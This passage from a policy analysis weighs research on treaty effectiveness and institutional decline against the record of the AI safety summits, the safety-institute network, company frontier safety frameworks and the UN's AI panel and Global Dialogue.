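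Treaties support the informal bodies too. The NPT already required its members to sell nuclear material to non-nuclear states only under international inspection, so the suppliers' guidelines made an existing duty stricter and more precise. The FATF expects countries to join the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing. Abolishing all binding rules and keeping only the informal meetings would remove much of what makes the meetings effective.

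AirClim's figures on Kyoto are more direct evidence that legal force helps, since countries with second-period targets cut their emissions by almost twice as much as other industrialised countries. But governments that planned deep cuts were more likely to accept a target, some of the reduction came before the protocol existed, and the pandemic lowered emissions in 2020. The second-period targets also did not become binding under international law until 31 December 2020. For most of the period, European companies were obeying the EU's own climate laws, which again suggests that domestic or regional law was what reduced emissions.

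The EU's law on airlines also set an expiry date for the suspension and required the Commission to judge CORSIA by a fixed deadline. The Commission therefore had to return to the subject in 2026, during an energy crisis and against the wishes of most of the airline industry. Political conditions shaped how far it went, but the law prevented it from quietly dropping the question, which a voluntary promise might not have done.

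On this evidence, the AI summits' non-binding status is not their main limitation. The FATF's standards are also non-binding, but its members have laws that make banks take account of its lists. An AI forum could work similarly if the states that control advanced chips and large markets already had laws restricting access to them and were willing to apply those laws based on the forum's findings. They could do this without a new treaty, but governments would then be free to change their minds.

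## What studies of many treaties and organisations show

Researchers have also compared dozens or hundreds of treaties and international organisations at a time, which reduces the risk of drawing lessons from a few famous cases. Their results support some of what the case histories suggest, especially about enforcement and payments to new members. But hardly anyone has collected data on whether a binding agreement weakens a broader forum.

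### Whether treaties achieve their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the evidence on whether treaties achieve what governments wanted from them. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects in numbers, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. It then combined the 82 better studies statistically, in a meta-analysis. Those studies covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

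The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their drafters intended.

This fits the argument about exclusion costs. A country can lower its tariffs for members of a trade agreement and keep them high for everyone else, but it can't reserve a healthier ozone layer for the countries that paid for it. Another explanation is that the effects of trade treaties may be easier to detect, because customs officials record trade in detail, while a government that tortures prisoners has reason to hide it.

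Hoffman's team also tested four features of treaties: complaint procedures, enforcement, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement was associated with larger effects, according to Global Strategy Lab's *GSL publishes groundbreaking global legal epidemiological research* (2022), a summary from the team's own institute. This partly supports the view that a bloc with penalties would change conduct more than one that only published reports. But Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow treaties suggests that governments may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. If so, the penalties would not have caused the compliance attributed to them.

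According to Hoffman's account, the effects were much smaller after ratification, and there were none after entry into force. This timing seems to count against the view that legal force makes the difference. The team concluded that successful treaties work mainly by spreading shared expectations among governments, which a non-binding summit could also do to some extent. However, governments and companies often prepare for a law before it applies to them, as DuPont did with CFC substitutes, so an early change may still be a response to a coming legal duty.

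The word "failed" in the study's title also needs careful interpretation. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, explains that the team converted results to Z-statistics to combine outcomes as different as trade flows and human rights. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 gives a Z-statistic of 2, and so does an effect of 20 with a standard error of 10. The method is therefore better at showing whether treaties had a detectable effect than how large it was. A few environmental treaties could also have been great successes despite the weak average for the group. The 53 treaties studied are a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 in existence, and the sample is probably weighted towards those that interested researchers or had good data.

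### Whether demanding treaties lose members

Many political scientists expect deeper treaties, which demand more of their members, to attract fewer countries. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested this in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), using 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country. They read each text and recorded whether it had certain features, such as numerical targets or financial aid. They used a regression to estimate how each feature was related to the number of ratifications by 2006, allowing for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

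| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

*Source: Bernauer and colleagues.*

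The model multiplies these effects. If a treaty with none of the features would attract 100 ratifications, one with specific targets would attract about 70. Offering assistance to all members as well would raise the number to about 125 (100 × 0.70 × 1.79), more than offsetting the ratifications lost because of the targets. This agrees with the history of the Montreal Protocol, which China and India joined only after its members had agreed to pay for compliance.

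The figure of 648% should not be taken literally. It would mean more than seven times as many members, which is impossible for any treaty that would already attract 30 or more countries. Negotiators who need poor countries to join are also more likely to offer them money, and Bernauer and colleagues say they could not fully correct for this. But they found that assistance mattered most to the poorest countries, as one would expect if the money had a real effect.

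The findings on monitoring and enforcement look encouraging for an AI bloc, since neither seems to deter countries from participating. But the study recorded only whether a treaty had such clauses, and most of those in environmental treaties may be little more than nominal. Governments would have no reason to avoid a treaty over inspections that never happen. Negotiators may also have weakened the texts beforehand to keep countries in, in which case the study probably underestimates how much strict targets deter them. Some problems may have been so difficult that negotiations never produced a treaty to include in the sample.

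Ratifications are a poor substitute for coverage, too, since the study counts a small state and a large polluter alike.

### When members can accept different duties

*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) gives a theoretical reason why a larger treaty need not be a weaker one. Earlier models assumed that every member must adopt the same policy, and under that assumption including reluctant states loosens the policy. For example, if eleven states vote on a single pollution limit, the median state's preference wins. When the states are ranked from the least pollution preferred to the most, the median is the sixth state if all eleven take part, but the third if only the first five do, so the smaller group sets a stricter limit.

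The trade-off disappears in Gilligan's model once each state can have its own limit. His numerical example has five states. Without a treaty, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2. State 1 proposes the terms.

| State | No treaty | Treaty among states 1–4 | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
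| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

*Units of pollution, rounded. Source: Gilligan.*

State 5 cuts its pollution by only a third, but the others value this enough that states 2, 3 and 4 will accept much deeper cuts in return. Letting in the reluctant state makes the treaty stricter for most of the members who were already willing.

However, State 5 would be better off outside the four-state treaty, because it would benefit from the others' cuts without making any itself. Gilligan prevents this by assuming that no treaty takes effect unless every invited state accepts it, and admits that this is a limitation. The model therefore explains how a broad agreement can be deep, but not how to get free-riders to join, which still requires penalties, payments or some other motive.

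Later work on trade suggests that timing also matters. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth arises when a large group of states makes its first agreement, because the states want different things. They expect no trade-off in follow-up agreements. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, notes that the few comparisons across different regimes, including one by Bernauer and colleagues, found little support for the trade-off.

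An AI agreement could use this flexibility to set training limits for countries with frontier developers and ask chip-producing countries to control exports. Countries with neither could accept lighter duties, such as reporting large data centres. A single computing threshold for every country would be closer to the older models and would give reluctant members a reason to push for a higher threshold.

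### How organisations fade and end

Organisations often continue to exist after they have stopped achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) sorted 70 international economic organisations into three groups for each year between 1948 and 2013. An organisation counted as alive if it met and its members traded at least as much with one another as a standard economic model predicted from their size, distance, language and similar factors. It counted as a "zombie" if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted, and as dead if it showed no activity. About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

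Zombie organisations can recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, stopped holding full meetings in 1994 after Libya refused its turn as president, and held its next one in 2012. Others succeed in a different field. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little in trade, but from 1990 it became an important peacekeeping organisation. Gray's main measure covers only trade, so it would miss that success, although the study includes further tests for other activities.

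Organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had real authority to act and worked in a city where people wanted to live. Gray estimated each city's appeal from the extra pay that the US government gives its employees in difficult postings. This pay is an indirect measure of staff quality, and organisations may also lose authority because they are already failing.

Gray expected economic organisations to be more likely to be dead or idle when more of them operated in the same region. In the main models, the number operating in a region each year had no statistically significant relationship with either outcome. This is mild evidence against the idea that competition displaces weaker organisations. But the count treats all competitors alike, so it can't show what happens when only one of them has binding rules.

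Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, examined how often organisations cease to exist. Of the 561 intergovernmental organisations in the dataset, all founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ended by 2015. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, cite a similar figure from another widely used dataset, in which 200 of 534 organisations had ended.

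The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had lasted less than 20. Successors replaced 61 of them, governments dissolved 58, another 40 merged into or joined a different organisation, and 48 ended through inactivity.

Organisations with worldwide membership lasted longer than regional ones, and those with many members lasted longer than those with few. Of the 47 organisations that existed when the First World War began, 31 survived its effects. The survivors had an average of 14 members in 1914, and the others had 7. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that a broad organisation can shift its work when it has trouble in one region or subject. But successful organisations also attract members, so a large membership may be a result of success rather than its cause.

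The share of organisations that ended rose again after the Cold War, from 5% in the 1980s to about 18% in the 1990s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks growing competition between organisations may be the reason, but her statistical model did not measure competition. Gray did measure it and found no effect, at least among economic organisations.

Some of the organisations that faded may have been displaced by others. After African governments founded the Organisation of African Unity in 1963, the older Conference of Independent African States gradually fell out of use. Nobody formally transferred its work, so the dataset does not list this as a succession. If a binding bloc made the AI summits irrelevant, it would probably happen this way.

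A member's departure is another possible warning sign, but an ambiguous one. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some kinds of withdrawal hasten an organisation's end. But when a region's most powerful state leaves, the shock can lead to reform, and countries may later return. An American or Chinese absence from one AI summit would therefore not be enough to predict the collapse of the summit series.

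### Is an idle summit series likelier than an abolished one?

Gray's and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's findings are compatible because the two studies count different things, although they seem to conflict on whether governments leave idle organisations in place. In Gray's data, zombies outnumbered dead organisations by almost four to one. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that governments deliberately closed, merged or replaced 159 of the 218 organisations that ended, or 73%. An organisation that works for ten years, idles for nine and is then dissolved would add nine idle years to Gray's data but one dissolution to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's.

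Neither study includes anything like the AI summits, because both cover organisations with a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni explicitly leaves out ad hoc conferences. The case for expecting the summits to fade quietly therefore rests on how they work. They have no founding treaty to terminate and no permanent office to close, so governments could end them just by no longer volunteering to host.

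Without a secretariat, a summit series could also end more quickly. Permanent staff have jobs to protect and often look for new tasks when the old ones run out, but a summit series has few people with that motive once a host's year is over. It could keep meeting with lower-ranking delegates and weaker declarations, or it could miss a year and never resume. Hosts are in place for 2027 and 2028, so a failure to find one for 2029 would be a clearer sign of trouble than a weak declaration.

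Gray (2026) has since proposed a framework for policymakers that sorts international organisations into four states of vitality by their observable behaviour over time, not by general impressions of success or decline. The same approach would suit the summits, whose reputation can change greatly from one meeting to the next.

### How much AI institutions overlap

Geith and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic count of AI institutions, coding more than a hundred. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), Geith and colleagues found no hierarchy among the institutions, a heavy concentration in Europe, and only weak differences in function. The 2026 paper uses this work as the starting point for its own comparison of fifteen AI bodies and texts.

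Many institutions already do similar work, so a new binding bloc would probably overlap with several of them. Overlap is one of the conditions for displacement, but it is not sufficient, since more than a hundred institutions coexist. This may be possible because most require little of their members, and a government can endorse five sets of similar principles almost as easily as one. Complying with two binding agreements could be harder if they required different audits of the same model.

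Counting institutions also gives each of them the same weight. Europe has many, but the leading frontier developers are American and Chinese, so a map of institutions is a poor guide to how well those developers are covered. Guey and colleagues also note that the study shows how institutions relate to one another but not what they value, and that it ends before the newest ones appeared. Because it describes the field at only one time, it cannot show displacement, which happens over time.

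### Questions these data cannot answer

None of these studies follows a broad forum before and after some of its participants adopted binding rules elsewhere. Hoffman's team measured whether treaties achieved their own aims, and Bernauer's team counted who joined them. A treaty could do well on both measures whether the older forum thrived, declined or stayed the same.

The research protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* describes a plan to compare international laws that bind a small group of countries with UN treaties that have almost 200 parties. This comparison could show which kind of agreement has more effect on its subject, but not how a small agreement affects a large one.

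States also choose which treaties to join, and this can make an ineffective treaty look successful. Suppose four countries already plan to cut their emissions by 20% and another four plan no cuts. If only the first four join a treaty, members' cuts will be 20 percentage points larger than non-members' even if the treaty changes nothing. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing countries with similar plans, but governments rarely publish what they would have done without a treaty.

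A better study would start with pairs of institutions, such as the GATT and the WTO, or the convention on conventional weapons and the landmine ban. For each pair, it would record who attended the older forum and what they agreed there for several years before and after the binding agreement. It would also need to compare these with similar forums that had no binding competitor. There may be too few good pairs for a reliable statistical result. The AI summits would not yet provide much of a baseline, because there have been only four, each with a different host and agenda.

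## The record of the AI summits and the UN dialogue

The number of endorsers of the AI summits' main texts rose from 29 at Bletchley Park in 2023 to 91 at New Delhi in 2026. Over the same period, the texts stopped addressing the dangers of frontier AI. No group of states had yet agreed to limit frontier training, so the change can't have resulted from such a group taking over the summits' work.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul: the risks of frontier models

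The Bletchley Park summit was small, with about 100 people from some 30 countries, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, a comparison of the first three summits by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed on a declaration about the opportunities and risks of frontier AI (UK government, 2023). According to a statement to the UK Parliament, the summit also resulted in a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Britain's AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind.

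A smaller group met at Bletchley on the second day, without China. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, discussed how governments and developers should work together on testing.

The leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the main declaration at Seoul in May 2024 (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then signed a second text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). They promised to work together on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). China signed neither text. But the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) joined a separate pledge by developers, according to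 *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy.

### Paris and New Delhi: adoption and access

France wanted a much larger meeting, and more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris in February 2025. The main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access to AI. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs that endorsed the declaration, while The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries on the day. They agreed to launch a platform for AI in the public interest and observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and energy use. France also announced €109 billion in planned investment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

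The New Delhi summit was larger still, and India opened it to about 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The version of the declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) published covers seven subjects, including skills, energy efficiency and access to computing. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk" or "frontier". One section recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". Frontier developers and Indian companies also made two voluntary commitments. One is to produce evidence on how people use AI, to help governments plan for its effects on jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed*.

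News reports gave different totals for New Delhi. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The introduction to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* mistakenly counts all 88 as countries. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), bringing the final total to 89 countries and two organisations. The published list has only 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two late signatories.

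| Summit | Endorsers of the main texts | Notable absentees | Main subject | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the leading AI powers | Frontier risk | A shared scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Work on risk thresholds; company safety frameworks |
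| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | United States, United Kingdom | Investment and adoption | Observatories on jobs and energy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and two organisations | Nigeria and Türkiye, which had both signed at Seoul | Access, skills and growth | Voluntary platforms and principles; data on AI use |

*Sources: CSIS, AI Seoul Summit, AI Impact Summit, IANS.*

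### Why the United States refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi

The same American administration made both decisions. In Paris it objected to the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS. The declaration also called for stronger AI governance and warned against "market concentration", which the country with the largest AI companies would not have welcomed. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that he had come to talk about opportunity and that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, as GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reported.

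A year later the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States then endorsed the declaration. Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that the administration opposes bureaucracy and centralised control, and he criticised the UN's Global Dialogue for its "atmosphere of fear". The declaration set up no regulator and referred to national sovereignty and industry-led measures, so the United States could sign it without changing its position.

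The United States also had a commercial reason to sign. Kratsios announced in the speech new finance and technical help for countries that buy American AI, and said that more than three-quarters of users of leading American AI platforms live abroad. The United States signed a separate declaration with India on the same day, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today. India held back the summit text for a day to collect more signatures.

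Brookings suggests that the endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, told AFP that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Both interpretations could be right, since the text required almost nothing of the United States.

Britain's decisions are harder to explain by the wording of the declarations. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration because it found too little in the text on global governance and national security. It signed the New Delhi declaration even though that text is no stronger on either subject. A government's signature on a summit declaration is therefore weak evidence of what it wants from AI governance.

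### A shared scientific report

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the governments at Bletchley commissioned this series of reports. A draft came out at Seoul, the first full edition a week before Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser to the second edition, and more than 100 experts contributed. The experts had full control over the content, so governments did not negotiate the findings line by line.

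The report is the clearest case of a summit producing something that outlasted the meeting, because the summit commissioned it. Its effect on policy is less certain. The United States did not back the 2026 edition, according to *Do AI summits work?* (2026), an article from the British research institute Chatham House.

### The network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also began at a summit. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders at Seoul agreed to cooperate on safety science, and six months later their institutes met in San Francisco to start the network. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but Kenya had been in the small testing group at Bletchley. In its *Mission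 Statement* (2024), the network gave its purpose as advancing AI safety, helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggesting solutions.

The word "safety" then disappeared from several names. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members' stated focus is now more on measuring what AI systems can do than on addressing the risks.

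Since the name change, the American standards agency, NIST, has published the members' first agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed a longer guide for independent testers, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, AISI. The guide covers how to choose a test, bring out a model's full abilities, and make results from different testers comparable. The Canadian institute separately considered which results testers should keep secret because they could help someone build a weapon.

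The United States was still a member in July 2026, despite opposing global governance. The narrower purpose may have made it easier to stay, though no member has given that as the reason. We don't yet know how many testers follow the guide, or whether it has changed how developers release models.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about those risks. The companies also had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

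Twelve of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an American organisation that tests AI models. The other eight, including all three Chinese companies, had not.

The Seoul pledge doesn't account for all twelve companies' frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before Seoul, and the pledge drew on them. The other nine came afterwards. More than half of the twelve companies announced their frameworks in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The companies had promised to publish by the Paris summit that February, so the deadline probably had some effect. But they also knew European legislation was coming, and the British government had been encouraging developers to publish safety policies since before Bletchley.

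Observers disagreed about whether the companies had met the deadline. CSIS, which considered whether companies had produced a framework, wrote that many had complied. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, looked at what the frameworks contained and found that most companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fulfilled every part of the pledge.

### How good the safety frameworks are

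*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's document scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard does not fully explain the low scores.

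Defining how much risk a company would accept was central to the Seoul pledge, but it was among the weakest parts of the frameworks, and no company scored above 25% on it. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. The study assessed what companies wrote, and a company could do more or less than its framework requires.

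All 20 signatories had promised to hold back a model whose risks they could not control. But METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve frameworks, which came from 40% of the signatories.

By mid-2026, some companies had weakened these conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. All four were among METR's eight, so at most four of the 20 signatories still have an unweakened condition, unless other companies have added one.

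| Company | Signed the Seoul pledge? | Grade for its safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F |

*Source for the grades: Future of Life Institute.*

Whether a company signed the Seoul pledge does not reliably indicate how good its framework is. Z.ai and Mistral both signed, but neither had published a full framework when the experts graded them two years later. The top grades went to the three companies that already had frameworks before the Seoul summit.

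These grades should be treated with some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, because those companies' customers add safety controls themselves. But Stelling and colleagues, using a different method, also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

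### From a voluntary pledge to a legal duty

The most important change to the Seoul frameworks came from legislation. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges it to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that five companies, including Meta and xAI, had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

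California and the EU have therefore taken over one of the summits' tasks, getting companies to publish frameworks. This is the only task on which they have come close to displacing the summits. But the Paris summit had moved on to investment before California passed its law, so legislators were partly filling a gap. They also relied on a kind of document that the Seoul pledge had helped to spread, which supports the view that non-binding texts can prepare the way for binding ones.

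A weakness of the Californian law is that it mainly holds a company to its own framework. A developer that has promised to pause at a threshold may break no rule if it removes the promise before reaching that threshold. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN now has its own scientific body and broad forum on AI, both of which came out of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that UN members adopted in 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Secretary-General António Guterres presented it as the first global and fully independent scientific body on AI's effects, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel's preliminary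 report (2026) covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its scope overlaps with that of the report series begun at Bletchley, which concentrates on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the panel counted over 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary and concentrated in companies.

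Governments discussed the panel's report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN member states together, but not all of them sent a delegation. The co-chairs counted 163 country delegations, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Both country counts are far higher than the number of endorsers at New Delhi.

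The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary, but the governments did not negotiate a declaration. The summary's recurring themes were unequal access to AI, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. One proposal, a "Dialogue of Dialogues", would connect existing initiatives and help smaller coalitions agree on common standards. Chatham House notes that it could not bind the United States or China. It might be more useful to other countries, for instance by making incident reports compatible so regulators can compare them.

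The dialogue has an advantage over the summits because it has a formal route to stronger decisions. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, explains that the dialogue's summaries will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, expected between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments could then add a negotiated text, start work on a treaty, or close the dialogue and the panel. Oweke, who previously represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that many of them value the UN because they can help write rules there before they depend on technology made elsewhere. The next dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Canadian research institute Bengio founded.

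The G7 also discussed AI at Évian in France in the summer of 2026. Brookings reports that the leaders considered child safety, secure supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, and that France included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions. The G7's work on AI has so far been voluntary, so a small membership is not enough to produce binding rules.

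### The summits on the five measures of relevance

Attendance has grown at most meetings, but the rank of the American delegation has not risen with it. The United States sent its vice president to Bletchley Park and Paris, and the director of a White House office to New Delhi. This single drop is weak evidence of a trend, especially since the United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's text.

New commitments on frontier safety peaked at the Seoul summit. Paris produced investment and research observatories, and New Delhi produced voluntary platforms and a pledge to share data on AI use. The developers' main safety promise of 2026 was the White House accord in September, which was not tied to a summit.

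The Bletchley and Seoul summits have the strongest record on conduct, with the scientific report, the institutes and up to nine new company frameworks. Paris and New Delhi have no comparable results so far, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because New Delhi took place less than ten months ago and platforms for skills or computing may need longer.

The signatures at New Delhi are weak evidence of demand from outsiders. Dozens of other countries joined 25 of the 27 that had signed the ministers' text at Seoul, but the host was actively collecting signatures and the New Delhi text required nothing. The four companies that joined the Seoul pledge late are slightly better evidence, because they promised to publish something.

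The summits still have no permanent staff, and each host pays for its own event. The institutes have staff and continue to meet between summits.

### Decline, or a different purpose?

Chatham House wrote during the New Delhi summit that the series had become too crowded to make progress on governance. Safety and security, which had once defined the agenda, now had to compete with promises to spread AI faster. Chatham House recommended working out solutions in smaller expert or regional meetings and using the large summits to spread them later. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits and would rather concentrate on the Global Digital Compact, the Global Partnership on AI and the UN panel.

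The opposing view is that a forum of 90 governments can be useful without writing strict rules. It can give countries without frontier developers a shared body of evidence and contact with the people who build the models, and start smaller groups that do the technical work. The institutes fit this view, since they grew out of two summits and continued after safety was no longer the summits' focus. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who wants binding rules, told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build on them.

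The evidence suggests that the summits have become less effective on frontier risk. The results that changed conduct came from the two smaller, more focused meetings, and the declaration with the most signatures does not mention frontier risk. The later summits may still help with access and skills, but their supporters would need to show that a country has trained people or obtained computing power because of them.

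The dates are strong evidence against the idea that a binding bloc displaced the summits. The agenda began to widen at Seoul in May 2024, when ministers put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, and had clearly changed by Paris in February 2025. States did not sign the agreement for the Shanghai organisation until July 2026, and the White House accord of that September is voluntary. Governments can also act in anticipation of a rule, but the European officials who doubted the summits in 2025 preferred other non-binding bodies, so any competition the summits faced then came from similar talks.

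The EU AI Act is a partial exception. It entered into force in August 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits, although its duties for general-purpose models began to apply only a year later. European governments kept taking part in the summits after adopting the law, and France hosted the next one. The summits' work did not move to EU institutions. The law may also have affected the Paris summit, because Vance used his speech there to attack European regulation of technology. Opposition to binding rules helped push safety off the agenda.

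Most of the change has more ordinary causes. France wanted investment, India wanted to speak for developing countries, and the United States had a new government from January 2025. Each increase in membership also added countries that use AI but do not develop frontier models.

The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, may reverse the trend. Oweke reports early signs that it will return to safety and security. The hosts could ask the 20 companies to account for their Seoul commitments, which the New Delhi declaration did not mention. If developers brought new commitments, the years since Paris would look more like a change of topic from host to host than a lasting decline.

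## Smaller AI agreements between governments so far

Outside the summits and the UN, governments have made smaller arrangements on AI, including a human rights treaty, the EU AI Act, a new organisation in Shanghai and a series of talks between the United States and China. Only the EU AI Act puts enforceable duties on frontier developers, and lawyers still disagree about whether those duties apply before a company releases a model.

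### The Council of Europe convention: 21 signatures, one ratification

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026. They are the EU, 15 of the Council's member states (including the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine) and five non-members: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. China is not among them. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification, by the EU. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of the Council's ministers in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

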